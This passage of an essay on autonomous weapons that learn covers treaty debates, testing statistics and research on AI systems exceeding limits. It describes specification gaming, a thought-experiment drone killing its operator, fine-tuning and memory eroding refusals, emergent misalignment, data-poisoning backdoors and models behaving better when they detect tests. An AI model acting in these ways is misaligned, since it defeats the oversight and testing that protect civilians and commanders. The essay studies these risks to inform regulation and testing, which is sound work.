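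France went further at the same meeting. Its delegate said the experts' report lacked some elements, and named legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters, and the technical side of testing as matters for further work. Türkiye had spoken a few days earlier as if the text still contained a clause on mission parameters, so it is somewhat unclear how much of that clause survived. The November decision to continue the talks leaves time to settle these points.

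Supporters of new rules reply that a general duty is easier to obey and enforce when specific rules spell it out. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the prohibitions in the December draft largely repeated existing law, and asked for more specific ones. Pakistan argued in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law. This seems right for systems that learn. A rule requiring the owner to compare each version with the approved one would help people find out that a weapon had become indiscriminate, even though it would not change what counts as an indiscriminate weapon.

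Russia adds that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law, because machines are precise and do not get tired. Mako responds by citing Russia's own conduct in Ukraine. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that these casualties were up 120 per cent from the previous year. Operators control some of the drones through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, so they can abort an attack until the last moment. Russian forces have still used such drones to hunt civilians deliberately.

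This is good evidence that human control does not guarantee lawful attacks. But it is little evidence for or against learning, because the figures do not separate drones with AI from those that people steer throughout, and better recognition software would not have stopped an operator who meant to hit a civilian. It may not support a treaty either, since a government that ignores the present rules might ignore new ones. Küsters and Conradie reply more broadly to the claim about precision. They find no evidence that AI targeting is reducing civilian casualties in practice, and argue that accurate identification helps little if there are so many targets that people have no time to check them.

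Some governments think it is too early for detailed rules. In September India warned against stigmatizing emerging technologies and impeding legitimate research. Küsters and Conradie reply that years before armies began using AI systems, researchers had described the main failures now visible in them, such as people trusting a machine's recommendation too readily. That is a fair answer for recommendation tools, which armies have used in several wars, but it is less persuasive for online learning in weapons, where there is almost no experience.

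### How many weapons learn in use

No publicly documented weapon in service appears to train its own target-recognition model during missions. Armies keep such details secret, and manufacturers call many things "learning", so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists. Still, the better-known systems suggest that online learning in lethal functions is rare. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and the Patriot air-defence system run on fixed if-then rules. Ukraine retrains its models offline, and the engineers behind the X-62A's dogfights did the same. NASA's F-15 did learn in flight, but it was a research aircraft.

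Commanders have good reasons to prefer drones that do not each learn separately. An officer who sends out forty drones plans on the assumption that they will behave alike, and troops nearby need to know what the drones will not attack. The officer could not assume this if each drone learned on its own. Small attack drones also have little opportunity to learn, because a drone may fly for only twenty minutes before it explodes on its target, and whatever it has learned is lost.

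If armies really do not want online learning in lethal functions, however, they would lose very little from a ban on it. Apart from the difficulty of defining learning, opponents' main remaining objection is that they may want the option later, which suggests that such learning may not stay rare.

How rare learning systems are also depends on what counts as learning. Weapons that update their weights while in use may be almost unknown, but systems that adapt through memory are common. The agents that Hegseth wants for managing battles would probably need memory to follow a weeks-long campaign. Commanders who would never accept a weapon that changed its own weights might accept an agent with memory because they don't think of it as a learning system.

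The argument about changing enemies also counts against the argument from rarity, because the faster the enemy adapts, the more an army gains from a weapon that can adapt without waiting for its engineers. Americans for Responsible Innovation says jamming is the best operational reason for autonomy, since a weapon that has lost contact must either carry on alone or become useless. It adds that the risk is also greatest then, because nobody can recall the weapon. A weapon out of contact can't receive a retrained model either, so learning on board may be its only way to keep up. This matters little for a drone that flies for twenty minutes, but an underwater vehicle on a two-month patrol could have time to learn, with nobody to check what it had learned.

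## Does learning carry systems past the limits set for them?

An underwater vehicle on a two-month patrol might learn something its makers never examined, but no military seems to have published an experiment showing what it would learn. The evidence comes mostly from simulated games and language models. It concerns two different changes, since a system may gain an ability that its limits did not cover or lose some of the restraint it acquired in training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the risks of robots and other AI with a physical body, makes the same distinction. It cites robots that acquired manipulation skills beyond their training data, and systems that refused fewer harmful requests after they had trained themselves.

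The two problems also need different remedies. If a system has gained an ability, the people responsible for it may need to set a broader limit. If it has lost restraint, the limit may have been broad enough, but learning could change it, so they need to keep the limit outside the part of the system that learns, such as in a separate monitor.

### Abilities nobody planned

The best-known experiment on unplanned abilities is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave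 the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse, and neither team earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

Both teams learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. They played against each other throughout, so every improvement on one side set the other a new problem. Six strategies appeared in turn:

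1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in all, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
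6. The hiders locked all the boxes before they built anything.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The seekers could ride a box because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. The designers had written that rule without noticing what it allowed. They also found hiders running out of the play area behind boxes, and agents exploiting small errors in the simulated physics.

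The ramps stayed locked throughout, but the hiders' defence failed because it blocked only one way into the shelter and the seekers found another. A ban on one named tactic has the same weakness, because a system that keeps learning may find another tactic that achieves the same result.

The result is less alarming for weapons in the field because the agents needed so much training. At a minute each, 380 million real games would take more than 700 years. A vehicle on patrol could not learn like this from its own experience, though its makers could train it this way in simulation, where the agents reached the fourth strategy in 34 hours. The agents also found fewer strategies when the researchers varied the play area less, and in some smaller-scale training runs they never reached the fourth.

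A successor, *AgentGarten* (October 2026), suggests that some agents need far less practice. In this technical report from the developer MirroS, one hider and one seeker took turns playing, using a model that already had general knowledge from its training. They saw only computer-generated pictures from their own viewpoint and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its attempts and added lessons to a written "playbook", which its agents received in the next round. The hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10, after at most 50.

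*AgentGarten* warns against comparing these figures directly with those from 2019, because the older agents started from random weights while the new ones had already learned what a ramp is for. The new agents may also have learned about the original experiment, which was widely discussed. The strategies were familiar, so the run is not evidence of surprising behaviour. The result is also the developer's own account of a single run. In another test, a simulated wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 over four rounds. It had only one attempt per round, so it is hard to know how much of that was luck.

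Still, the agents improved through written notes, without needing to change the model's weights. An army that froze the weights of such a system would not have stopped it from learning to use the ramp.

### Meeting the letter of a goal

Learning can also go wrong when a system has the abilities its designers wanted but they have described its goal badly. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) define specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as finding an effective but unintended way to earn reward. In one of their cases, researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, a computer war game, and rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health and shields. One of the game's armies has shields that grow back. Instead of destroying these units when they had the chance, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

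Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose that an enemy unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Destroying it at once earns 150 points. If the agents let the shields recover fully n times before they finish the unit off, they earn

150 + 50n

so they do best by prolonging the fight for as long as they can do so safely. The researchers wanted quick victories, but they had rewarded damage. After they closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself, according to Dharna and colleagues.

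Having a person give the rewards does not always help. In one experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot claw and judged which attempts came closest to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A weapon that learned from an operator's clicks could have the same problem, since the operator would reward whatever looked like a correct identification on the screen.

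In both cases, the designers had never included the restraint in the goal, so learning did not weaken it. Dharna and colleagues collected their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, so we cannot infer from these cases how common the problem is. But the cases show that experienced researchers can miss a loophole in a simple score, and "destroy the enemy's air defences while sparing civilians" is much harder to turn into a score than damage in a computer game.

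### The drone that turned on its operator

A famous military example of specification gaming was only a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its human operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept it from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalized killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported that the simulation had taken place. The air force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The thought experiment came from outside the military, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

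The story is therefore best examined as an argument, not as evidence of what drones do, and it depends on several assumptions. The score must reward destroying missile sites without penalizing disobedience enough to deter it. If the drone learns by trial and error, the simulator must allow it to attack the operator, and it must sometimes have done so during training and then scored higher.

The most important assumption in the story, and the source of much of its danger, is that the drone may fire when it receives no message from its operator. If it needed the operator's approval to fire, it could no longer score after killing the operator or destroying the tower. Engineers can require that approval on a test range, but armies want some weapons to keep operating when jamming cuts the link, and those weapons must be allowed to fire without a reply at least some of the time.

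### Restraint lost through further training

The evidence that learning weakens restraint is more direct, although it comes from language models. Developers limit these models by training them to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the refusals survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers that had no harmful purpose.

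Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. A third model, GPT-4, graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade.

| Model | Harmless training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
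| Llama-2 | Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, fully harmful replies rose from about 18 to about 105. These models are old, and a different grader might have given somewhat different figures, but restraint weakened in all five cases. Deliberately harmful training data weakened it much further.

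The learning rule shows why harmless data can do this. Let R(w) be the probability that a model with weights w refuses a harmful request. A learning step that reduces the error E on the new examples changes that probability by approximately

R(w′) − R(w) ≈ −η ∇R(w) · ∇E(w)

where the dot means the sum of the products of matching entries, as in the overlap between the bus and the ambulance. The probability stays the same only if this sum is zero, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes it zero. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may simply forget its earlier safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless. The second explanation seems likely to be at least part of the answer, because in these collections the right response to an instruction is nearly always to carry it out.

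An obvious remedy is to include examples of refusals in the new training data, so that forgetting them increases the error. When the researchers added 250 such examples to the first training set, the harmful share fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. It was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 per cent with 1,000. Even the lowest of these is more than three times the original 5.5 per cent.

People chose the data in that study, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked at systems that produce their own. In one method, a language model invents programming tasks and then learns by solving them. Every model tested this way gave fewer safe answers afterwards. The decline was gradual in the two models measured at every tenth step of a 200-step run. Some of these models had probably received little safety training, so they were not a demanding test of whether limits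 hold. A more worrying case was an agent trained to operate a computer, which avoided phishing websites at first but no longer did so after it trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks.

Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights don't change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software repairs and had it write down the strategies it used. With these notes available, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. It apparently neither refused nor carried out the remaining quarter.

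The notes presumably recorded how to finish a job but not which jobs to refuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report that includes later tests of this effect, describes the general pattern. An agent saves interactions that went well and retrieves one as a guide when a new request resembles it. The hide-and-seek agents acquired useful skills in much the same way. An army that wanted an assistant to learn from experience would therefore have to find out whether the assistant's notes improved its skill, weakened its restraint, or did both. If they weakened its restraint, the army could delete them. In the coding experiment, deleting the notes would restore the agent that refused 99.4 per cent of the requests.

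Memory can also encourage specification gaming. The same team wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience linked some action to good feedback, then tested leading models on a new request. In one case, a medical agent had apparently learned that reassurance pleased people, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the approved action more than 60 per cent of the time, even though it harmed someone's interests. The researchers wrote these memories to expose the problem, so the figure does not measure how often it would arise without them. But an assistant that saved its commanders' reactions could plausibly learn that they like long target lists.

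### When a narrow lesson spreads

In the experiments with harmless data, the models became less likely to refuse. Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write computer code with security holes, without warning the user. GPT-4o then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a course on computer security, although the code was the same. The models had apparently generalized from what the examples implied about the character of whoever wrote them.

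Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to character types, including one it calls a "toxic persona". The effect also appeared after training on incorrect answers in other subjects, during reinforcement learning, and in models that had never received safety training. Because the models without safety training had no trained refusals to lose, a loss of restraint cannot fully account for the effect.

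*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its researchers identified a component of this kind in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that the component affects misalignment, at least in the model they studied.

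The form of the training data seems to matter too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to persona features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

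These results concern models that can take on a character, such as a planning assistant built on a language model, but not a classifier that recognizes trucks. An army might well fine-tune such an assistant on records of past attacks. It is unknown whether this would make the assistant more callous in other matters. The experiment with the security course suggests that it might not, if the records made clear why each attack was lawful. If the assistant did become more callous, the damage might be reversible, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could undo the effect. Harmless data weakened the refusals of Qi and colleagues' models but helped the models in this study, probably because they started in a much worse state.

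### Learning from the enemy's data

None of these experiments involved an outsider trying to corrupt the learner. An enemy would try, and one way is data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted examples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. The study's team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

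Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden response that would make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

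For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attack had needed 0.1 per cent, as an earlier study assumed, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Collecting more clean data is therefore a poor defence, because it lowers the percentage of poisoned text but not the number of poisoned documents.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training, but it is a fairly mild failure, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to cause a subtler one. But in a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger appeared, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. When they trained a different set of poisoned models further on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened,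 at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

All of these models were language models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to images from a drone, but the general problem does. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that poisoned training data could make a targeting model consistently mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and that its operators would be unable to notice at the time. In war, some of the training data is also footage of the enemy. The enemy could paint an unusual mark on a few hundred decoys and wait for the footage to reach the other side's engineers.

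The enemy controls what its vehicles look like but usually not how the other side labels them. If people label the footage, the enemy has to fool those people to poison the training data. If a weapon learns online, with labels from a second sensor or its own guesses, fooling the equipment may be enough. Poisoning is therefore a stronger argument against automatic labelling than against learning as such. Freezing a model prevents the enemy from adding more poisoned data but does not remove any that may have entered before the freeze.

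### How far the results carry over to weapons

None of these experiments tested a weapon, and how relevant they are depends on which part of a weapon learns. A classifier takes no actions, so it cannot discover a tactic as the seekers did. The main risks from its learning are wrong labels and lessons that affect similar objects, as in the bus example, along with forgetting and poisoning.

Hide-and-seek is a closer model for software that steers. Engineers often train such software by trial and error in a simulator, where it can play millions of games and exploit any mistake in the physics or the scoring. A trick that relies on faulty physics may be useless in a real aircraft, because the fault exists only in the simulator. A badly chosen scoring rule is more dangerous, since a tactic that scores well may also work outside the simulator.

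The findings on lost restraint apply most directly to planning assistants and battle-management agents, because armies are building these on the same kinds of commercial language model that researchers have tested. If such an assistant lost a restriction on what it may recommend, the person who approves its recommendations would have to catch the error.

AI agents exceeded their authorized scope in several tests in 2026, while developers were training and evaluating them. None of these cases involved learning in the field, so they show that a system can exceed its limits without learning anything new after approval. They are a reason to doubt trained limits in general, but they provide little evidence about whether learning during a mission makes those limits less reliable.

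There is also evidence that not learning can be dangerous. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US military used Maven, its AI system for analysing images, to monitor the movement of refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. Its models had been trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and were of little use in Ukraine. The remedy was to train them further on satellite images of Ukraine.

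The laboratory results could overstate or understate how often a learning weapon would get past its limits. Researchers who study failures choose conditions that make failures likely, and they rarely publish cases in which a system learned and stayed within its limits. But most of these experiments were short, had no enemy, and let the researchers inspect everything afterwards. They are also weak evidence about a learning system behind an independent monitor, because most of the limits they tested were in the model's weights, its score or the designers' expectations. Researchers could test such a monitor by training an agent like the seekers behind it for hundreds of millions of games and counting how often the agent got past.

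## Can testing keep up with a system that changes?

If a learning agent failed to get past its monitor in ten thousand games, that would be encouraging, but it might still succeed in the next ten thousand. We can use statistics to estimate how far to trust a test record in similar, untested situations. But a test is evidence only about the version tested, so after every change someone has to decide how much the old trials still count. The Pentagon must re-test a changed weapon, but that requirement does not specify how many new trials are enough.

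### What a clean record proves

Take a classifier that sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military truck, and call each such mistake a failure. Testers show it n civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record is, and statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out, called the 95 per cent upper bound, satisfies

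(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

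Under this rule, manufacturers can fail the test even when their system is good enough. A classifier that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. Programme staff under pressure may be tempted to repeat the test until there are no failures, which would make the result meaningless.

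The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand video frames of the same bus are closer to one trial than to 3,000, and results from vehicles filmed in a desert are poor evidence of how the system will perform at a port. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect. Even with a good sample, technical scores may not correspond to performance in operations, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

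### A year of weekly updates

Suppose an army tests its classifier on 500 new civilian vehicles every week for a year and never records a failure. That makes 26,000 trials. If the classifier was frozen throughout, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/26,000, or about 0.012 per cent. If engineers installed a retrained version every week, each version has only its own 500 trials, and its upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is 52 times as high for the same amount of testing.

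On a patrol that passes 2,000 civilian vehicles, an average of about 0.2 vehicles would be wrongly accepted at a rate of 0.012 per cent, and 12 at a rate of 0.6 per cent. The army would need 3,000 trials a week, or 156,000 a year, to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every weekly version.

The 26,000 trials still support the lower figure for the average of the 52 versions. But one version could have a failure rate close to 0.6 per cent while the other 51 were perfect, and the average would then understate the risk during the week that version was in use. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If all 52 versions had a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, two or three of them would probably complete their 500 trials without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident about all 52 versions at once, the army would have to replace the 3 in the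 rule with about 7, which raises the upper bound on each version's failure rate to 1.4 per cent.

Online learning leaves no time to test each new version, so testers would have to test the learning process itself. Each trial would be a complete simulated mission, which fails if the drone comes to accept a civilian vehicle as a target at any point. By the same rule, 3,000 missions without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would fail.

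Choosing those missions well is difficult. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, describe a program that learns in use as a higher-order function, which takes a set of data and produces another function. So testers have to choose whole histories of experience as well as individual images, and the order of those experiences may matter. Twenty encounters can occur in more than two quintillion different orders. Most of these surely make no difference, but an enemy would look for one that does, and a random sample could easily miss it.

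### When old evidence can carry over

Engineers usually reuse earlier test results after an update, since starting over each time would waste good evidence. To do so, they assume that the new version resembles the old one in some way, and the strength of the evidence depends on which assumption they can defend.

In conventional software, engineers can often argue that an update did not touch the part that matters. A new map display does not affect a run-time monitor or the code that enforces a geofence, provided that the parts really are separate. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that autonomous systems be designed so that engineers could upgrade them piece by piece without repeating every regression test. This recommendation does not help much with a learned model, where the same weights affect many answers, as they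 did for the bus and the ambulance. Retraining can even produce a different model from the same data, because training usually involves random choices.

Engineers can also measure how similar two versions are. Count every wrong answer as a failure, whether about a truck or a civilian vehicle, and let d be the share of vehicles on which the two versions disagree. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where they disagree, so

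p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

Estimating d takes little work because engineers can run both versions on recorded footage that nobody has labelled. Suppose the approved version passed 3,000 trials, and the two versions agree on all 30,000 vehicles in the footage. The approved version's failure rate is then at most 0.1 per cent and the disagreement rate at most 0.01 per cent, so the new version's failure rate is at most 0.11 per cent. The first two bounds each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so the combined bound holds with at least 90 per cent confidence. If the versions disagree about 150 vehicles, people need to check only those 150. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, lists a method of this kind, called differential testing.

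This method is limited because engineers retrain a classifier to change its answers. If the enemy has put new netting on its trucks, a useful update will classify those trucks differently from the old version. Old footage also contains no examples of what the enemy will do next. The method is therefore best for showing that an update has not changed how the classifier handles familiar cases, which is still useful when those cases include civilian vehicles such as buses.

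A programme manager who instead argues that the update process has always worked is relying on a sample of versions, not vehicles. Even if testers knew that all 52 of the year's versions were good, by the rule of three, up to about 6 per cent of future versions could still be bad. That estimate also assumes that the process stays the same, which it would not if an enemy began poisoning the training data in week 53.

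### A test used too often

The weekly example assumed that the testers found 500 new vehicles each time. If they reused the same 500 images, a frozen classifier would repeat its answers, and a year of testing would reveal no more than the first week. Reuse can do more damage when the classifier changes. Engineers see which images the latest version got wrong, adjust the training, and test again. After enough rounds, the classifier may perform better on those 500 images than on new ones.

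Cynthia Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in the journal *Science* in 2015. They generated data with random labels, so any classifier should be right only about half the time on new examples. They built a classifier from the variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the test data. It scored more than 60 per cent on the test data, although it had learned no real pattern and nobody had deliberately cheated.

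Their remedy was to put a program between the analyst and the test set. If a model scores about the same on the training and test sets, the program reports only the training score, which the analyst already knows. If the scores differ, it reports the test score with random noise added. The analyst learns less about the test set from each query, so the set stays useful for longer.

Luck can also mislead an army whose engineers never look at the test images. Suppose that 52 versions all wrongly accept 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, but make their mistakes on different vehicles. On a test of 1,000 civilian vehicles, a typical version will make 10 mistakes, but there is nearly a four-in-five chance that at least one version will make 4 or fewer. An army that chose the version with the best score would then think it had more than halved the danger to civilians, even though all the versions were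 equally dangerous.

It is less certain how much this matters in practice. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best ones on the old test were generally still the best on the new one. The team concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because of reuse. This is reassuring about reuse, but the team had tried to collect the new photographs in the same way as the old ones, so the drop is worrying for testing in general.

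### Models that behave differently in tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop language models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that reasoning this way made the models take fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

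Anthropic described a similar problem later that month in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed activity inside the model that they associated with recognizing artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares models that behave differently when tested to malware that stays inactive in a sandbox, the sealed environment where security researchers examine suspicious programs. The comparison is useful for testers, but malware is written to do this, whereas a language model may learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

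The rule of three assumes that trials are a fair sample of behaviour in use. If a planning assistant refuses unlawful requests only when they look like a test, a million clean trials would put a very low upper bound on its failure rate in tests but give almost no information about how often it would fail in a war. Testers would do better to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, for example by replaying records of actual missions with one request changed. They would also have to keep checking the assistant after the army began using it.

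A truck classifier can do well in tests and poorly in the field, even though it does not reason about whether it is being tested. If every military truck on the test range stands on the same pale gravel, the classifier may have learned to recognize the gravel rather than the trucks.

### What each remedy can show

Automated regression tests are probably the cheapest remedy, and the Pentagon's manual requires testers to automate as much as they can. A pass shows that the new version still handles the cases that people thought to save, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The Defense Science Board added that learning software may find a better answer than the one on file, so a changed answer is not necessarily a fault. This is a difficulty for tests of supply plans, where several answers may be acceptable, but less so for tests involving a civilian bus, where a changed answer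 is nearly always wrong.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to make more tests from saved cases. They tested four face-recognition systems on altered photographs of faces, with glasses or make-up added or the hair changed. The correct identity was already known because these changes don't affect it. Military testers could similarly add mud, snow or netting to pictures of vehicles. But a hundred altered copies of each of 30 photographs are not 3,000 independent trials, because a classifier that misidentifies a bus in one photograph will probably misidentify it in many of the altered copies.

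Sealed test sets are a better defence against reuse. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with their own data. It must include unfamiliar conditions, and testers should enlarge it over time. A good score on such a set is strong evidence that the system will perform well on new examples of the same kind. But the test becomes less reliable with use, because developers learn something every time a version fails. Testers therefore need to replace the examples as well as hide them. They most need examples of the enemy's latest disguise, which are often the hardest to get.

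Simulation can supply far more trials than a test range, but its value depends on how well the simulator matches reality. The earlier inequality applies here too. If d is now the share of cases in which the simulator and the real world give different results, then

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

A hundred thousand clean simulated missions would give a bound of 0.003 per cent for the first term. But if engineers have compared only 100 of them with live flights, and all 100 matched, d could still be as high as 3 per cent. The bound for real missions is therefore about 3 per cent, and another million simulations would hardly improve it. The Defense Science Board recommended using live trials for extreme cases across the system's range of performance. That is a sensible use of 100 flights, because a simulator is most likely to be wrong in these cases. However, the rule of three would no longer strictly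 apply, because the sample is not random. The board also found that some Pentagon programmes did not update their simulation models when the design changed. In such a programme, d may grow every time the system is updated.

Drift alarms monitor a system after it enters service. The software tracks a quantity that should stay fairly stable, such as the share of vehicles that a classifier accepts as trucks, and warns people when it changes too much. Suppose that this share is normally 5 per cent and the software checks it after every 400 vehicles. The average count is then 20 acceptances per check, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the alarm is set at 34, about three standard deviations above normal, false alarms will occur only once in several hundred checks.

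If the true share doubles to 10 per cent, this alarm has about an 86 per cent chance of going off at the next check, but if it rises to 6 per cent, the chance is only about 3 per cent. If the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon wrongly accepts rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the danger to civilians triples, but the alarm will almost certainly miss the change because it adds less than one acceptance per check. The alarm can also go off because the enemy really has sent more trucks. It helps people decide when to look, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a weapon is still safe. To find small changes in the error rate, someone has to establish what some of the vehicles really were.

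A staged release limits how many people a bad update can endanger. An army might install a new version on 20 drones out of 1,000, wait a week, and continue if nothing has gone wrong. A faulty version would get about one-fiftieth of the exposure in that week that it would get in a full release. The army could reduce the risk further by first running the new version on live sensor data while the old one still controlled the weapon, so that people could compare the two versions' outputs. A staged release works less well with online learning, because after a week the 20 drones may no longer represent the other 980.

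Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. The manual calls for the ability to roll back a system, disengage it or switch it to a safer mode when performance becomes a problem. Rollback restores a version with a known test record, but it also restores that version's weaknesses, including its failure to recognize whatever prompted the update. If the system has a memory, engineers must restore that too. Rollback cannot undo an attack, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and whether the drone is in contact at that point.

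### Who does the testing

All these remedies need people with time, data and expertise. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2016 that the Pentagon's methods were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts", partly because such software has no fixed behaviour for testers to examine exhaustively. The board also criticized the strict separation between developmental and operational tests, because commercial developers get better results by alternating small releases with small tests. It suggested starting with logistics software, since experts can quickly judge whether a supply plan is good. In its *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the board again called for improvements, including a trained workforce and more modern infrastructure.

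The Pentagon did write new guidance. The manual on AI took effect in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. Manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

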